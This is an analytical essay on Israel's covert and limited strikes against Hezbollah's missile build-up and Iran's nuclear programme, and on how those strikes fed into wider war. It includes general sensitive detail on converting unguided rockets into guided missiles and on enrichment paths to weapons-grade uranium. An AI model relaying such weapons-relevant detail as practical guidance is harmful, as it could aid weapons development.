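Hezbollah had about 12,000 rockets and missiles in 2006, according to Israeli estimates in a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. USIP's *Hezbollah's Iranian Arms* puts the number at 15,000. Before October 2023, the usual estimate was about 150,000. The Lebanese analyst Qassem Qassir gave that figure to the Wall Street Journal, and INSS's *The Scope of Hezbollah's Weaponry* put the arsenal at over 150,000 in June 2024.

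Other estimates of Hezbollah's rocket arsenal were much lower. The Alma Center, an Israeli research group that studies threats from the north, put it at 75,000, not including 150,000 mortar shells. Calcalist's *Hezbollah's rocket arsenal* gives Alma's breakdown as about 65,000 rockets with a range of up to 80 km, 5,000 medium-range rockets and 5,000 weapons with a range of more than 200 km. The Israeli military's number may have been lower still. In November 2024 the journalist Yaakov Lappin relayed army assessments, first published by the Israeli news site Walla, that Hezbollah had begun the war with some 44,000 short-range and 5,000 medium-range rockets. Hezbollah's arsenal had at least tripled since 2006, and may have grown more than tenfold.

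The campaign deserves only part of the blame for the growth of Hezbollah's rocket arsenal. Herzog was already estimating more than 100,000 rockets in 2015, so much of the growth seems to have come before the campaign or in its slow first two years. Israel was also letting ordinary rockets through. The total therefore reflects the limits Israel set for itself more than its air force's performance, and the number of accurate missiles is a fairer test.

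### From whole missiles to suitcases

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the shots should land. BICOM's *Hezbollah's Precision Missile Project* (2019), a briefing by a British pro-Israel research group, cites the missile expert Mike Elleman's calculation that, with a CEP of 100 metres, it would take 20 to 40 Fateh-110 missiles to be 75% confident of destroying a hardened military target. With a CEP of 50 metres, ten would be enough. The missiles scatter over an area, so halving the radius cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter. Israel has only 12 power stations and one main international airport, so a few hundred accurate missiles could threaten it in a way that tens of thousands of inaccurate rockets could not.

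In 2016, Iran switched from sending finished missiles to sending parts, according to a timeline in the IDF's *How Hezbollah Built Precision Missiles in Lebanon* (2019). The parts travelled by land, by sea and on civilian flights to Beirut.

The parts were for converting Hezbollah's Zelzal-2s, unguided Iranian rockets, into guided missiles. BICOM estimated that Hezbollah had about 14,000 of them. The Zelzal-2 is about 8.5 metres long and similar in size and weight to the guided Fateh-110. Technicians replace one section of the rocket with one containing satellite navigation, a guidance computer and a control system. Small external fins then steer the rocket in flight. A trained crew with the right equipment could convert a rocket in a few hours for $5,000 to $10,000.

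Conversion made the shipments much harder for Israel to stop. A finished missile needs a large truck, but the components are the size of a small suitcase, and USIP reports that Iran smuggled kits in hand baggage on commercial flights. Israel bombed Damascus airport in June 2022 to disrupt this traffic. Bombing could close an airport for a few weeks, but Israel had almost no way to find kits in passengers' luggage.

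Hezbollah first tried to convert rockets in Syria, but continued Israeli air strikes forced it to move the work to Lebanon, The Jerusalem Post reports. Iran and Hezbollah seem to have considered Lebanon safer, according to The Washington Institute. Israel was afraid to bomb there, though it had been bombing Syria freely.

In Lebanon, Israel tried publicity instead. In September 2018 Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly satellite pictures of three sites in Beirut where he said Hezbollah was making missiles. He later said Hezbollah had closed them, but Janes notes that nobody verified the original claim. *Not by the Media Alone* (Riemer, 2018) concluded that such disclosures had failed to stop the project. The production sites were also easy to move. An Israeli officer quoted by BICOM said a "factory" might be no more than a small room. Israel had more success against large machines. In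 August 2019 its drones hit equipment in Beirut that reportedly included an industrial mixer for missile fuel, weighing about eight tonnes, that Hezbollah was about to move somewhere safer.

### How many accurate missiles?

In September 2018 Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, boasted that Israel had failed and that his movement now had precision missiles. Most outside estimates were modest until 2024. *Hezbollah's Precision Threat to Israel* (Allison, 2023) called the missile project "largely ineffective" three weeks after the war began. The Alma Center's *The Northern Arena and the Shiite Axis* then gave a much higher estimate.

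| Date of estimate | Accurate missiles | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | "small and negligible" capabilities | Gadi Eisenkot, quoted by BICOM |
| 2019 | perhaps 20 | Israeli officials, cited by BICOM |
| 2019 | about 200 | other experts who spoke to BICOM |
| October 2023 | several dozen, maybe 100 | Israeli estimates, cited by Allison |
| June 2024 | a few thousand | Alma Center |
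| November 2024 | hundreds at the start of the war | Israeli military, cited by Lappin |

Alma earlier estimated that Hezbollah had dozens of precision missiles, or possibly just over 100, according to JNS's *Hezbollah possesses several dozen precision missiles*. Hezbollah may have sped up production, but Alma was also counting more kinds of weapon. The earlier estimate mostly covered medium-range ballistic missiles of the Fateh type, while the 2024 figure includes guided rockets. The Alma Center's *The Iranian Precision Weapon Vision Expands to Hezbollah's Short-Range Rockets* argues that Hezbollah was also adding guidance to its small Grad rockets. A guided Grad can threaten an army base near the border but not a power station in central Israel.

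Everyone who made these estimates had a reason to favor a high or low number. Israeli generals defending their campaign wanted a low one, while Israeli diplomats asking Europe for sanctions benefited from a high one, as did Nasrallah, who wanted to deter an attack. "Hundreds" is the most believable estimate for the larger missiles, because the Israeli military gave it late in the war, after months of destroying and capturing Hezbollah's weapons, and it was higher than the estimates Israel had used during the campaign.

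### The factory under the mountain

Iran's most expensive response to the strikes was an underground missile plant at Masyaf in western Syria. *Israel destroyed reported Iranian underground missile factory in Syria ground raid* (Axios, 2024) cites sources who said Israeli strikes had destroyed most of Iran's missile production in Syria, so Iran decided to build the plant inside a mountain, where bombs could not reach it. The site was close to Lebanon, which would leave Israel little time to hit the finished missiles on their way there.

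Construction of Iran's underground missile factory in Syria began in late 2017, according to TWZ's *Inside Israel's Commando Raid On Iran's Underground Missile Factory In Syria*. The plant was 70 to 130 metres underground and shaped like a horseshoe, with raw materials going in at one end and missiles coming out at the other. Israel expected it to make between 100 and 300 missiles a year. A plant like this would add as many missiles in one year as smuggling did in three to ten years in the example above, where 30 a year got past the air force.

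Israel watched the site for more than five years. All Israel News' *Secret infiltration and an earth-shaking blast* reports that four air strikes failed to stop the work, and that the plant produced its first prototypes in August 2024. Sources told Axios that the military had considered a ground raid at least twice but did not get approval because of the danger.

On the night of 8 September 2024, four helicopters flew 120 soldiers in low over the sea. Air strikes nearby made the operation look like an ordinary bombing raid and blocked the roads. The soldiers killed the guards, broke through some doors and opened others with the factory's forklifts, which some of them had trained to drive. They put explosives on the machinery, including the mixers for missile fuel, and blew up the plant as they left. None of the Israeli soldiers was hurt. Israel said it had killed about 30 guards and soldiers,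 while Syrian media reported 14 dead.

Israel kept quiet about the raid on the factory until January 2025, after Assad had fallen. Netanyahu then called it one of Israel's most important "preventive operations". The term "preventive" fits because the factory was barely working when Israel attacked it.

The raid was a clear success, but it is little evidence that a campaign kept below open war can work. Years of bombing had led Iran to build an underground plant that bombing could not destroy. Israel twice judged a raid too dangerous, and went ahead only after it had been exchanging fire with Hezbollah for eleven months. However, Iran had spent nearly seven years and a great deal of money on a few prototypes, and a plant on the surface would probably have been quicker to build.

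### Would the arsenal have been worse without the strikes?

Kohavi defended the campaign on the grounds that the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's weaponry, "certainly in comparison to what they sought", Crisis Group reports. He said Soleimani had wanted hundreds of surface-to-surface and anti-aircraft missiles, tens of thousands of militiamen and a second Hezbollah on the Golan.

Iran's failure to complete its plan is weak evidence by itself that the strikes worked, because plans are often unrealistic and the description of this one came from Israel, Iran's enemy. Iran also achieved part of the plan for a time. In Naharnet's *Israel prevented Iran from deploying 'hundreds of missiles' in Lebanon, Syria*, Kohavi says there were tens of thousands of militiamen at the peak. Carmit Valensi of INSS told the Wall Street Journal that Iran's forces had mostly withdrawn from near the Israeli border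 to eastern Syria. She called the strategy effective but not enough to deal with Iran's presence there.

Other factors also held Iran back. BICOM mentions American sanctions, which left Iran short of money. Allison attributes part of the project's failure to the loss of two commanders. Soleimani, whose death was not a result of Israel's campaign, died in 2020, and Mohammad Hejazi, who had led the missile work in Lebanon, died a year later.

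Iran's behaviour is better evidence for Kohavi. Sending a finished missile is simpler than smuggling parts, training technicians and hiding workshops under apartment blocks or mountains, so Iran would hardly have done all this if the trucks had been getting through. The low number of conversions also supports him. Hezbollah had thousands of suitable rockets and each conversion took only hours, yet USIP repeats BICOM's estimate that it converted between 20 and 200 from 2016 to 2019. Kits or skilled people must have been scarce, and the strikes are a likely reason for any shortage of kits.

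The defence is therefore convincing for large guided missiles and for Iran's bases in Syria. It is much less convincing for Hezbollah's ordinary rockets, and it doesn't cover the cheaper accurate weapons that Hezbollah acquired while Israel concentrated on the missiles that could do the most damage. By 2024 Alma estimated that Hezbollah had about 2,500 drones. Hezbollah also had the Almas, a guided anti-tank missile that Iran is thought to have copied from an Israeli one captured in 2006. To Vima reports that Hezbollah's drones hit an Israeli radar balloon in May 2024 and an anti-drone system in June.

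### What open war destroyed

Before the war, Alma predicted about 3,000 Hezbollah launches a day for at least the first ten days, and some in the Israeli military expected more than 10,000. Hezbollah fired far less than that after Israel went from limited exchanges to a full offensive in September 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, October 30, 2024* (2024) put its fire at 100 to 200 rockets a day. A later update by the Institute for the Study of War (2024) gave an average of 44 a day for November.

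The campaign between the wars was only a small part of the reason Hezbollah left so many rockets unfired. Most of them were ordinary rockets, which the campaign had allowed to accumulate. Hezbollah failed to fire them mainly because Israel had just killed its leaders, wounded thousands of its members with exploding pagers and bombed its depots and launchers. Having fewer accurate missiles may well have reduced the damage to Israeli bases and power stations, but nobody can say by how much, since Hezbollah was in no condition to use everything it had. A single drone still killed four soldiers at a base near Binyamina and injured about 60 people.

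On 29 October 2024 Yoav Gallant, then defence minister, estimated that Hezbollah had about 20% of its rockets and missiles left. Lappin relayed similar army assessments, in which short-range rockets had fallen from 44,000 to below 10,000, medium-range rockets from 5,000 to under 1,000, and precision weapons from hundreds to fewer than 100. Such claims need some caution. When an unnamed Israeli source said a few weeks earlier that half the arsenal was gone, Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, told Calcalist that anyone saying so was "wrong and misleading".

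Hezbollah had also fired many of the missing rockets. Ynetnews' *Hezbollah down to less than a third of its rocket and missile* puts the number at more than 14,000 by that autumn, although USIP's *Graphics* counts only about 8,800 rockets, missiles and drones in the first year. If the higher number is right, Israel destroyed or captured about 25,000 short- and medium-range rockets, most of them in about two months. The campaign between the wars had never reduced the stockpile in Lebanon. In the formula, a decade of strikes had targeted the supply, *s*, and the war finally raised *d*.

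War did not disarm Hezbollah either. In April 2026, a month into renewed fighting, Israeli assessments reported in Shafaq News' *Israeli military assesses Hezbollah can sustain fire for up to two months* (2026) put its stock at 8,000 to 10,000 rockets, close to what Israel thought it had left in late 2024. Hezbollah was using guided missiles again, and its fire reached Tel Aviv and Ashkelon. Beeri wrote that September, in *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat* (2026), that Hezbollah had suffered unprecedented damage but was still investing in its recovery. In October, a Reuters report in Ynetnews' *Hezbollah rebuilds drone arsenal with Iranian cash* (2026) described the same effort and Hezbollah's difficulty in replacing its commanders. A Lebanese security source quoted in Naharnet's *Hezbollah rebuilding defensive, not offensive, capabilities* (2026) called such claims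 exaggerated and said that Hezbollah was only fortifying its remaining positions.

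## What did sabotage do to Iran's nuclear programme?

Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme by weeks or months at a time, and Iran responded by doing more advanced nuclear work and allowing less inspection. Two attacks in 2021 are the clearest examples. In April an explosion wrecked much of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and in June someone attacked a workshop at Karaj that made parts for enrichment machines. Iran blamed Israel for both. Israel claimed neither, although Israeli public radio quoted unnamed intelligence sources who said the Mossad had carried out the first. The damage at Natanz is easier to measure than the effects of almost anything Israel did in Syria, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted the working machines before and after the explosion.

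### Why a programme is harder to set back than a convoy

When Israel bombed a truckload of missiles, Hezbollah lost them. An attack on a laboratory or factory destroys equipment, but the engineers still know how to make more and keep what they learned from using it. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, thought that Iran's enrichment experiments that year might be giving it "irreversible knowledge". The programme's owner can also respond by spreading the work over more sites, moving it underground, keeping inspectors out or speeding it up, and a government that has just been attacked will find all of these easier to justify at home.

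The effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that a country just starting nuclear research may find rebuilding too expensive, or may not find a foreign supplier willing to help. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and it has invested too much to give up easily. Iran's programme was advanced in 2021, since the country built its own centrifuges.

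Centrifuges, connected in groups called cascades, spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to put many of its centrifuges in storage in return for relief from sanctions.

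Natanz had recovered from earlier sabotage by Stuxnet, a computer virus discovered in 2010 that many people believe the United States and Israel developed. By the usual estimate, it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them within months, and the plant's output of enriched uranium kept rising.

### The explosion at Natanz

The explosion on 11 April 2021 cut the power to the main underground enrichment plant at Natanz. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said 60 centrifuges might have been damaged. Albright and colleagues later estimated that Iran had lost at least half of those installed, or about 3,000. They couldn't be sure, because Iran had stopped letting inspectors see how many spares it took from storage.

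The IAEA's count of working cascades is more reliable. The April figures come from its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of several reports with that title that year. The May and August figures come from later reports in the series, and Albright and colleagues relay the IAEA's November figures.

| Date in 2021 | Working cascades of the oldest model (IR-1) | Working cascades of newer models | Total |
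|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 24 May | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 August | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Mid-November | 28 | 8 | 36 |

By August, about four and a half months after the explosion, the plant was running more cascades than before it. Israeli newspapers had predicted a setback of at least nine months, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Many accounts date the recovery to November, when Albright and colleagues wrote that the plant appeared to have almost fully recovered.

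The loss of output was smaller still. If the number of working cascades rose steadily from zero on the day of the explosion to 20 on 24 May, and then to 36 on 25 August, the plant would have lost about seven weeks of normal production. The stockpile figures are roughly consistent with this. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew by 273 kg in the quarter of the explosion, compared with 525 kg in the quarter before, according to a news report republished by Energy Bulletin.

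Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had promised to replace the damaged machines with better ones, but Iran mostly didn't. In November, 28 of the 36 working cascades still used the older IR-1 centrifuge, and Iran had announced its plans for the newer models before the explosion. The replacement IR-1s were probably spares that the nuclear deal had required Iran to put in storage. Such a reserve can run out, so a second explosion of the same size might have done more lasting harm.

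### Did the explosion cause the jump to 60%?

On 13 April, two days after the explosion, Iran notified the IAEA that it would start enriching uranium to 60%, and it did so on 17 April. Hassan Rouhani, then president, called the decision a direct response to the attack, while Araghchi said that Iran needed the material for medical isotopes. According to Crisis Group, Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran had no credible civilian need for it.

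Iran could move so fast because it did the work in a different building, a small pilot plant above ground at Natanz, where two cascades of newer centrifuges were already enriching uranium to 5%. Engineers had to change how they fed these machines, but they did not have to build new ones. Damage to thousands of centrifuges underground did not stop the pilot plant from making far more dangerous material. By late May the 60% operation used about 350 centrifuges, compared with nearly 6,000 at the main plant before the explosion.

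It is harder to say whether the explosion at Natanz in April 2021 caused the decision, because Iran had already been breaking the limits of the nuclear deal for almost two years. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran exceeded the limit on its stockpile in July 2019 and began enriching to 5% a week later. That November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant where the deal had banned it. In January 2020 it announced that it no longer accepted any operational limits, and in January 2021 it reached 20% enrichment.

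Iran was also using 60% enrichment to bargain. The explosion came a week into indirect talks in Vienna about restoring the deal, and stopping this enrichment was a valuable concession that Iranian negotiators could offer. In a letter to the UN, reprinted in The Iran Primer (2021), Zarif said that Iran's nuclear measures would now take "a significant upward leap" but that Iran would reverse them if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran was already expanding its enrichment before the explosion. The day before, Rouhani ordered technicians to start feeding gas into a cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges at Natanz, apparently the same cascade that was soon making 60% uranium.

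The promise of 1,000 more centrifuges is weak evidence that Iran was retaliating. Araghchi made the promise on 13 April, but Iran had already planned to add 1,024 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz. Its notice to the IAEA is dated 9 April, two days before the explosion, although it arrived on 12 April. The two plans may not be the same, since Araghchi said the new machines would have 50% more capacity and the IR-1 is Iran's oldest model. If they are the same, Iran presented an existing plan as revenge and was slow to carry it out. By mid-November it had installed only one of the six cascades.

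The 60% notice, by contrast, is dated after the explosion. Most likely, the collapse of the nuclear deal led Iran to raise its enrichment levels, and the explosion determined when it took the next step and perhaps how large that step was. Iran might have gone to 60% later in 2021 anyway, since the talks stalled and a harder-line president took office that summer.

The value of the attack is doubtful. Iran lost about seven weeks of production, mostly of uranium enriched to 5%, but it began to build up a stock much closer to weapons grade. It had 2.4 kg of 60% uranium in May 2021 and 17.7 kg in November, and the IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kg in June 2025. If the explosion led Iran to start enriching to 60% more than a couple of months earlier than it otherwise would have, the attack probably did more harm than good.

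### Karaj and the cameras

Iran had restricted inspections before either attack, so the explosion at Natanz can't be blamed for those restrictions. From 23 February 2021, under a new law, Iran stopped allowing inspections beyond its basic obligations and stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras at several sites. The law took effect after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear physicist (Iran Primer), and that earlier covert attack may have helped to bring it about. American sanctions were another motive, and the law's title includes the words "Lift Sanctions" (IAEA, 2021).

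But the cameras kept running. Iran and the IAEA agreed in February that Iran would store the recordings for the time being. If the talks succeeded, inspectors could watch the recordings and check that nothing had gone missing. The inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge".

The attack on 23 June broke that continuity at Karaj. The workshop there made rotor tubes and bellows, which are essential centrifuge parts, and had four IAEA cameras. Iran first said it had foiled the attack, but Israel National News reports that satellite photographs showed extensive damage. Iran removed the cameras and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September. One camera was destroyed, and its recording unit and storage medium were missing. Another was badly damaged, and the other two looked intact.

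Iranian officials gave several reasons for keeping the cameras out. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the cameras were no longer needed because other countries had broken their commitments under the nuclear deal, according to AP's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removing damaged IAEA monitoring cameras* (2021). His agency also complained that the IAEA's silence about the attack had encouraged sabotage, Crisis Group reports. By November Iran was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras to plan the operation. The IAEA "categorically" denied that the cameras had played any part, according to AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021).

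Eslami's explanation does not account for why Iran treated Karaj differently from the other sites. On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service their equipment, and it gave them access everywhere except Karaj. The National (2021) reports that Iran was still refusing to let them reinstall the cameras there in mid-November. The American withdrawal, the talks and the new law affected all the sites equally, but only Karaj had just been attacked. This is the best evidence that sabotage itself reduced inspection, even if Iran was also glad of the excuse.

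The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Karaj was making centrifuge parts again. Nobody outside Iran knew how many. Albright and colleagues warned that the inspectors could not tell whether Iran was sending finished centrifuges to a secret store or even a secret enrichment plant. Before the attack, the information the inspectors lacked was on memory cards that Iran might one day hand over, but no cameras were recording the new production.

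Iran agreed in December to let the cameras return, but in January 2022 it told the IAEA that it had stopped production at Karaj and moved it to Isfahan. A European diplomat quoted by NDTV (2022) said the new site was "better protected". In April Iran opened another parts workshop at Natanz, with machines from Karaj. The IAEA (2022) installed cameras there but still had no access to their recordings, according to The Business Standard's *Iran is opening new centrifuge-parts workshop at Natanz* (2022). Some accounts say the equipment went underground. Natanz and Isfahan both have underground facilities, but the IAEA did not publicly identify the exact site at Isfahan.

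The move underground was clearer after July 2020, when an explosion destroyed the plant at Natanz where Iran assembled its centrifuges. Many people again suspected Israel. Iran then began building a new assembly plant in tunnels nearby. Excavation was slow, and officials cited in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) did not expect the plant to open in 2022 or 2023. The institute thought the tunnels might also hold a small enrichment plant. Iran opened an interim assembly centre in April 2021, nine months after the explosion. As with the missile factory at Masyaf, attacks made the work slower and more expensive, but the permanent replacement would be much harder to attack.

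### Iraq after the Osiraq raid

People often cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981 as proof that such attacks work. Eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. Israeli agents had earlier tried sabotage, damaging the reactor's cores in an explosion at a French plant in April 1979. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991, and many American officials gave the raid much of the credit.

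In the 2005 article *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter argues that they were wrong. Iraq wanted to make plutonium in the reactor, but the reactor's design was poorly suited to producing it. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would probably have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one bomb, even if it had evaded every inspection. Evading them would have been hard, because French technicians worked at the site every day and diverting enough plutonium for a bomb would have meant about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. Reiter expects that France would have noticed and cut off the fuel.

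The raid also seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a nuclear weapon. Within months he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist imprisoned since 1979, and told him to build one in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors kept checking the ruined reactor while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

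*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) uses new Iraqi sources and goes further than Reiter. It concludes that Israel's attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer says the reactor was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if they later acquired a more suitable one. Reiter thinks Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. If so, Israel attacked a real weapons programme ineffectively, rather than helping to create the programme it feared.

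The main defence of the raid is that it delayed Iraq's programme. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter summarises, points out that Iraq had to give up plutonium and learn to enrich uranium, which was harder and took longer. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was slower. Reiter answers that the plutonium route would probably have failed, and that Iraq still had not solved other bomb-design problems by 1991. Yet he also cites Jafar's estimate that Iraq's secret centrifuges would have been ready by 1993 or 1994.

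Tamsett is probably right that enrichment was a harder route, but the delay only mattered because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, which Israel could not have planned. The war and inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear programme. Without them, Iraq might have built a bomb, and people might now see the raid as the cause.

Iran was a harder target than Iraq. Iraq had bought its reactor from France, and when France declined to replace it, Iraq had to start again with a technology it barely understood. Iran could build its own centrifuges to replace those lost at Natanz. But after an attack, both countries committed themselves more deeply to nuclear work and let inspectors see less of it.

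### The programme after the bombing of 2025 and 2026

Open war did far more damage to Iran's nuclear plants than sabotage had. Israel attacked them from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iranian officials have since said the country no longer enriches uranium. Israel and the United States began attacking again on 28 February 2026. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to a factory that made heavy water, which some reactors use.

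Iran's enriched uranium may have survived. The last estimate before the war included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, and inspectors had verified nearly all of it. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged in late 2025 that this stock had probably survived the June strikes. Early in 2026 the IAEA and Western governments also believed most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it was thought to be in tunnels at Isfahan, where the IAEA reported regular traffic near the entrance in February 2026.

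Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium makes the loss of its big plants less decisive than it sounds. Albright and colleagues calculated in 2021 that a few cascades of advanced centrifuges could quickly turn about 40 kg of this uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Iran would need a small hidden plant, working centrifuges and access to the uranium, but it would not need to rebuild Natanz. Outsiders cannot rule out that it has any of the three. Iran would still have to turn the material into a weapon.

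The war also ended most inspection. The IAEA stopped its work when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the same day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. In February 2026 Iran argued that normal inspections were impossible while it was under threat of attack.

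Inspectors had resumed some work in Iran by then, but stopped again when the bombing restarted on 28 February. By early June 2026 they had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. The IAEA said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile or whether enrichment had stopped. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, which it attributed to losing access in February 2021 to the workshops that made them. Five months later, Murphy reports, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

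Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

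## Did the campaign help to bring about the wars with Iran and Hezbollah?

The campaign did not start the wars, but it contributed to a misjudgment of Iran that brought the two countries into direct conflict. Hamas and Hezbollah were not responding to strikes in Syria when they attacked Israel in October 2023. Six months later, Israel killed three Iranian generals in Damascus, expecting Iran to tolerate the attack as it had tolerated hundreds of earlier strikes. Instead, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel from Iranian territory. Israel still uses limited strikes, but it now carries them out in Lebanon as well as Syria, far more often and mostly openly.

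### The Hamas attack

About 5,000 attackers crossed from Gaza on 7 October, according to Ynet's account of the Israeli army's inquiry. They killed about 1,200 people and kidnapped 251. The army released its findings in February 2025, and The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* reports that Israel had for decades given Iran and Hezbollah priority over Gaza. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu told the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and to keep Gaza calm.

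Some reviewers connect this directly with the campaign between the wars. A Jewish Insider report on the inquiry makes the connection in its title, *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). An INSS article (2024) lists the assumptions that collapsed that day, including that Hamas was weak and deterred and that the "war between the wars" was keeping Iran and Hezbollah in check.

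It is less clear that the campaign took attention away from Gaza. All Israel News reports that Iran and Hezbollah were already the top priorities before 2014, when the campaign was barely a year old and had involved six strikes. The campaign was therefore more a result of those priorities than a cause of them. The army also had information about Hamas, but its intelligence officers missed at least ten warning signs in two years, and officials admitted that they had read the signals without seeing what they meant. More analysts might have helped, but only if some of them had doubted that Hamas was deterred.

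In *How Israel can defend itself in the future*, Schanzer says he thinks Israel's one serious error in the campaign was to leave Hamas out of it, and that in this sense one could argue the campaign made the massacre possible. He also finds it remarkable that Israelis hardly mentioned the campaign in the soul-searching that followed. But this is an argument for a wider campaign. Leaving Hamas alone was a consequence of the northern strikes only if Israel lacked the aircraft or intelligence to do both, and Israel had bombed Gaza heavily as recently as 2021.

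A more convincing link is Israel's belief that regular, limited force would keep all its enemies deterred. An article in War on the Rocks argues that deterrence in Israel gradually changed from a calculation of costs and benefits into an assumption. The army mounted operations to "charge the deterrence batteries", and the article's author knew of no later study of whether any of them had deterred anyone. In 2025 a committee under Sami Turgeman, a reserve general, reviewed the army's inquiries. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that intelligence and conceptual failures came first among the six main causes the army then published. The quiet in Syria probably made the belief look sounder than it was, although Israel had other reasons for holding it about Gaza.

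### The strike on the Damascus consulate

On 1 April 2024 an air strike destroyed a building beside the Iranian embassy in Damascus. USIP reports that it killed three generals and four other officers of the Revolutionary Guards. The most important, Mohammad Reza Zahedi, commanded the Quds Force in Syria and Lebanon. His deputy, his chief of staff and a member of Hezbollah also died. The officers had been meeting Palestinian militia leaders to discuss the war in Gaza.

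Iran considered the building a consulate, but Daniel Hagari, the Israeli military's spokesman, told CNN that it was a Quds Force base disguised as a civilian building. The military would not say who had bombed it.

Israel began planning the strike two months in advance, and the war cabinet approved it on 22 March, according to a New York Times account carried by the Irish Times and based partly on internal Israeli defence records. The records list the responses Israel expected, including small attacks by Iran's allies, but none came close to what Iran did. Israel told the United States about the strike only moments before the bombs fell.

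Israeli military intelligence had a recent precedent. In December 2023 Israel had killed another senior Quds Force officer, Razi Mousavi, near Damascus, and Iran had responded only through its allies. The Jerusalem Post calls that killing a "trial rehearsal" for which the intelligence forecast had been completely right. Over the previous decade, Iran had not retaliated for most Israeli strikes.

Nobody seriously challenged the forecast. After an intelligence failure in 1973, Israel gave the Mossad a large analysis division so that it could disagree with the army. But The Jerusalem Post found that the army consulted the Mossad only in general terms, about a month before the strike, and alongside other theoretical scenarios. The newspaper acknowledges that such operations often develop too quickly for wide consultation. That explanation is weak here because ten days passed between the cabinet's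 approval and the strike, although Israel may have learned only late where Zahedi would be.

By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. None of the 408 missions in Norkin's five years led Iran to attack Israel from Iranian territory, so the risk per mission was probably below 3/408, or about 0.7%. But the rule works only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Most of the 408 missions were strikes on weapons and bases. Israel had never before killed three Iranian generals in a diplomatic compound, so the rule could not put a limit on the risk of that kind of strike.

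*Iran Has Retaliated Against Israel* (Young, 2024) explains that Iran had put up with the earlier killings because it was successfully building a military infrastructure in southern Syria, which a major war would have put at risk. On this account, Iran's patience depended less on fear of Israel than on what it gained by waiting. The attack on the compound ignored diplomatic protection, and it came when Israel had been trying for six months to change the rules in Syria and Lebanon in its favour.

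### Iran's reply

Iran attacked on the night of 13–14 April. The New York Times reported 185 drones, about three dozen cruise missiles and 110 ballistic missiles, while The Jerusalem Post put the total at around 350. Israeli, American, British, French and Jordanian forces shot down most of them before they reached Israel. About 75 entered Israeli airspace. Israel shot down most of these, and the few that got through did little damage.

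It is unclear whether Iran wanted the attack to end that way. A week earlier, it had told Oman that it had to strike back but would keep the attack contained, and it kept a line open to Oman throughout the night. Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, afterwards called the attack "a limited operation". Israeli officials believed that Iran had been enlarging its plans all along and wanted at least some of the missiles to get through. Both accounts could be true, since Iran may have wanted to do visible damage without starting a war.

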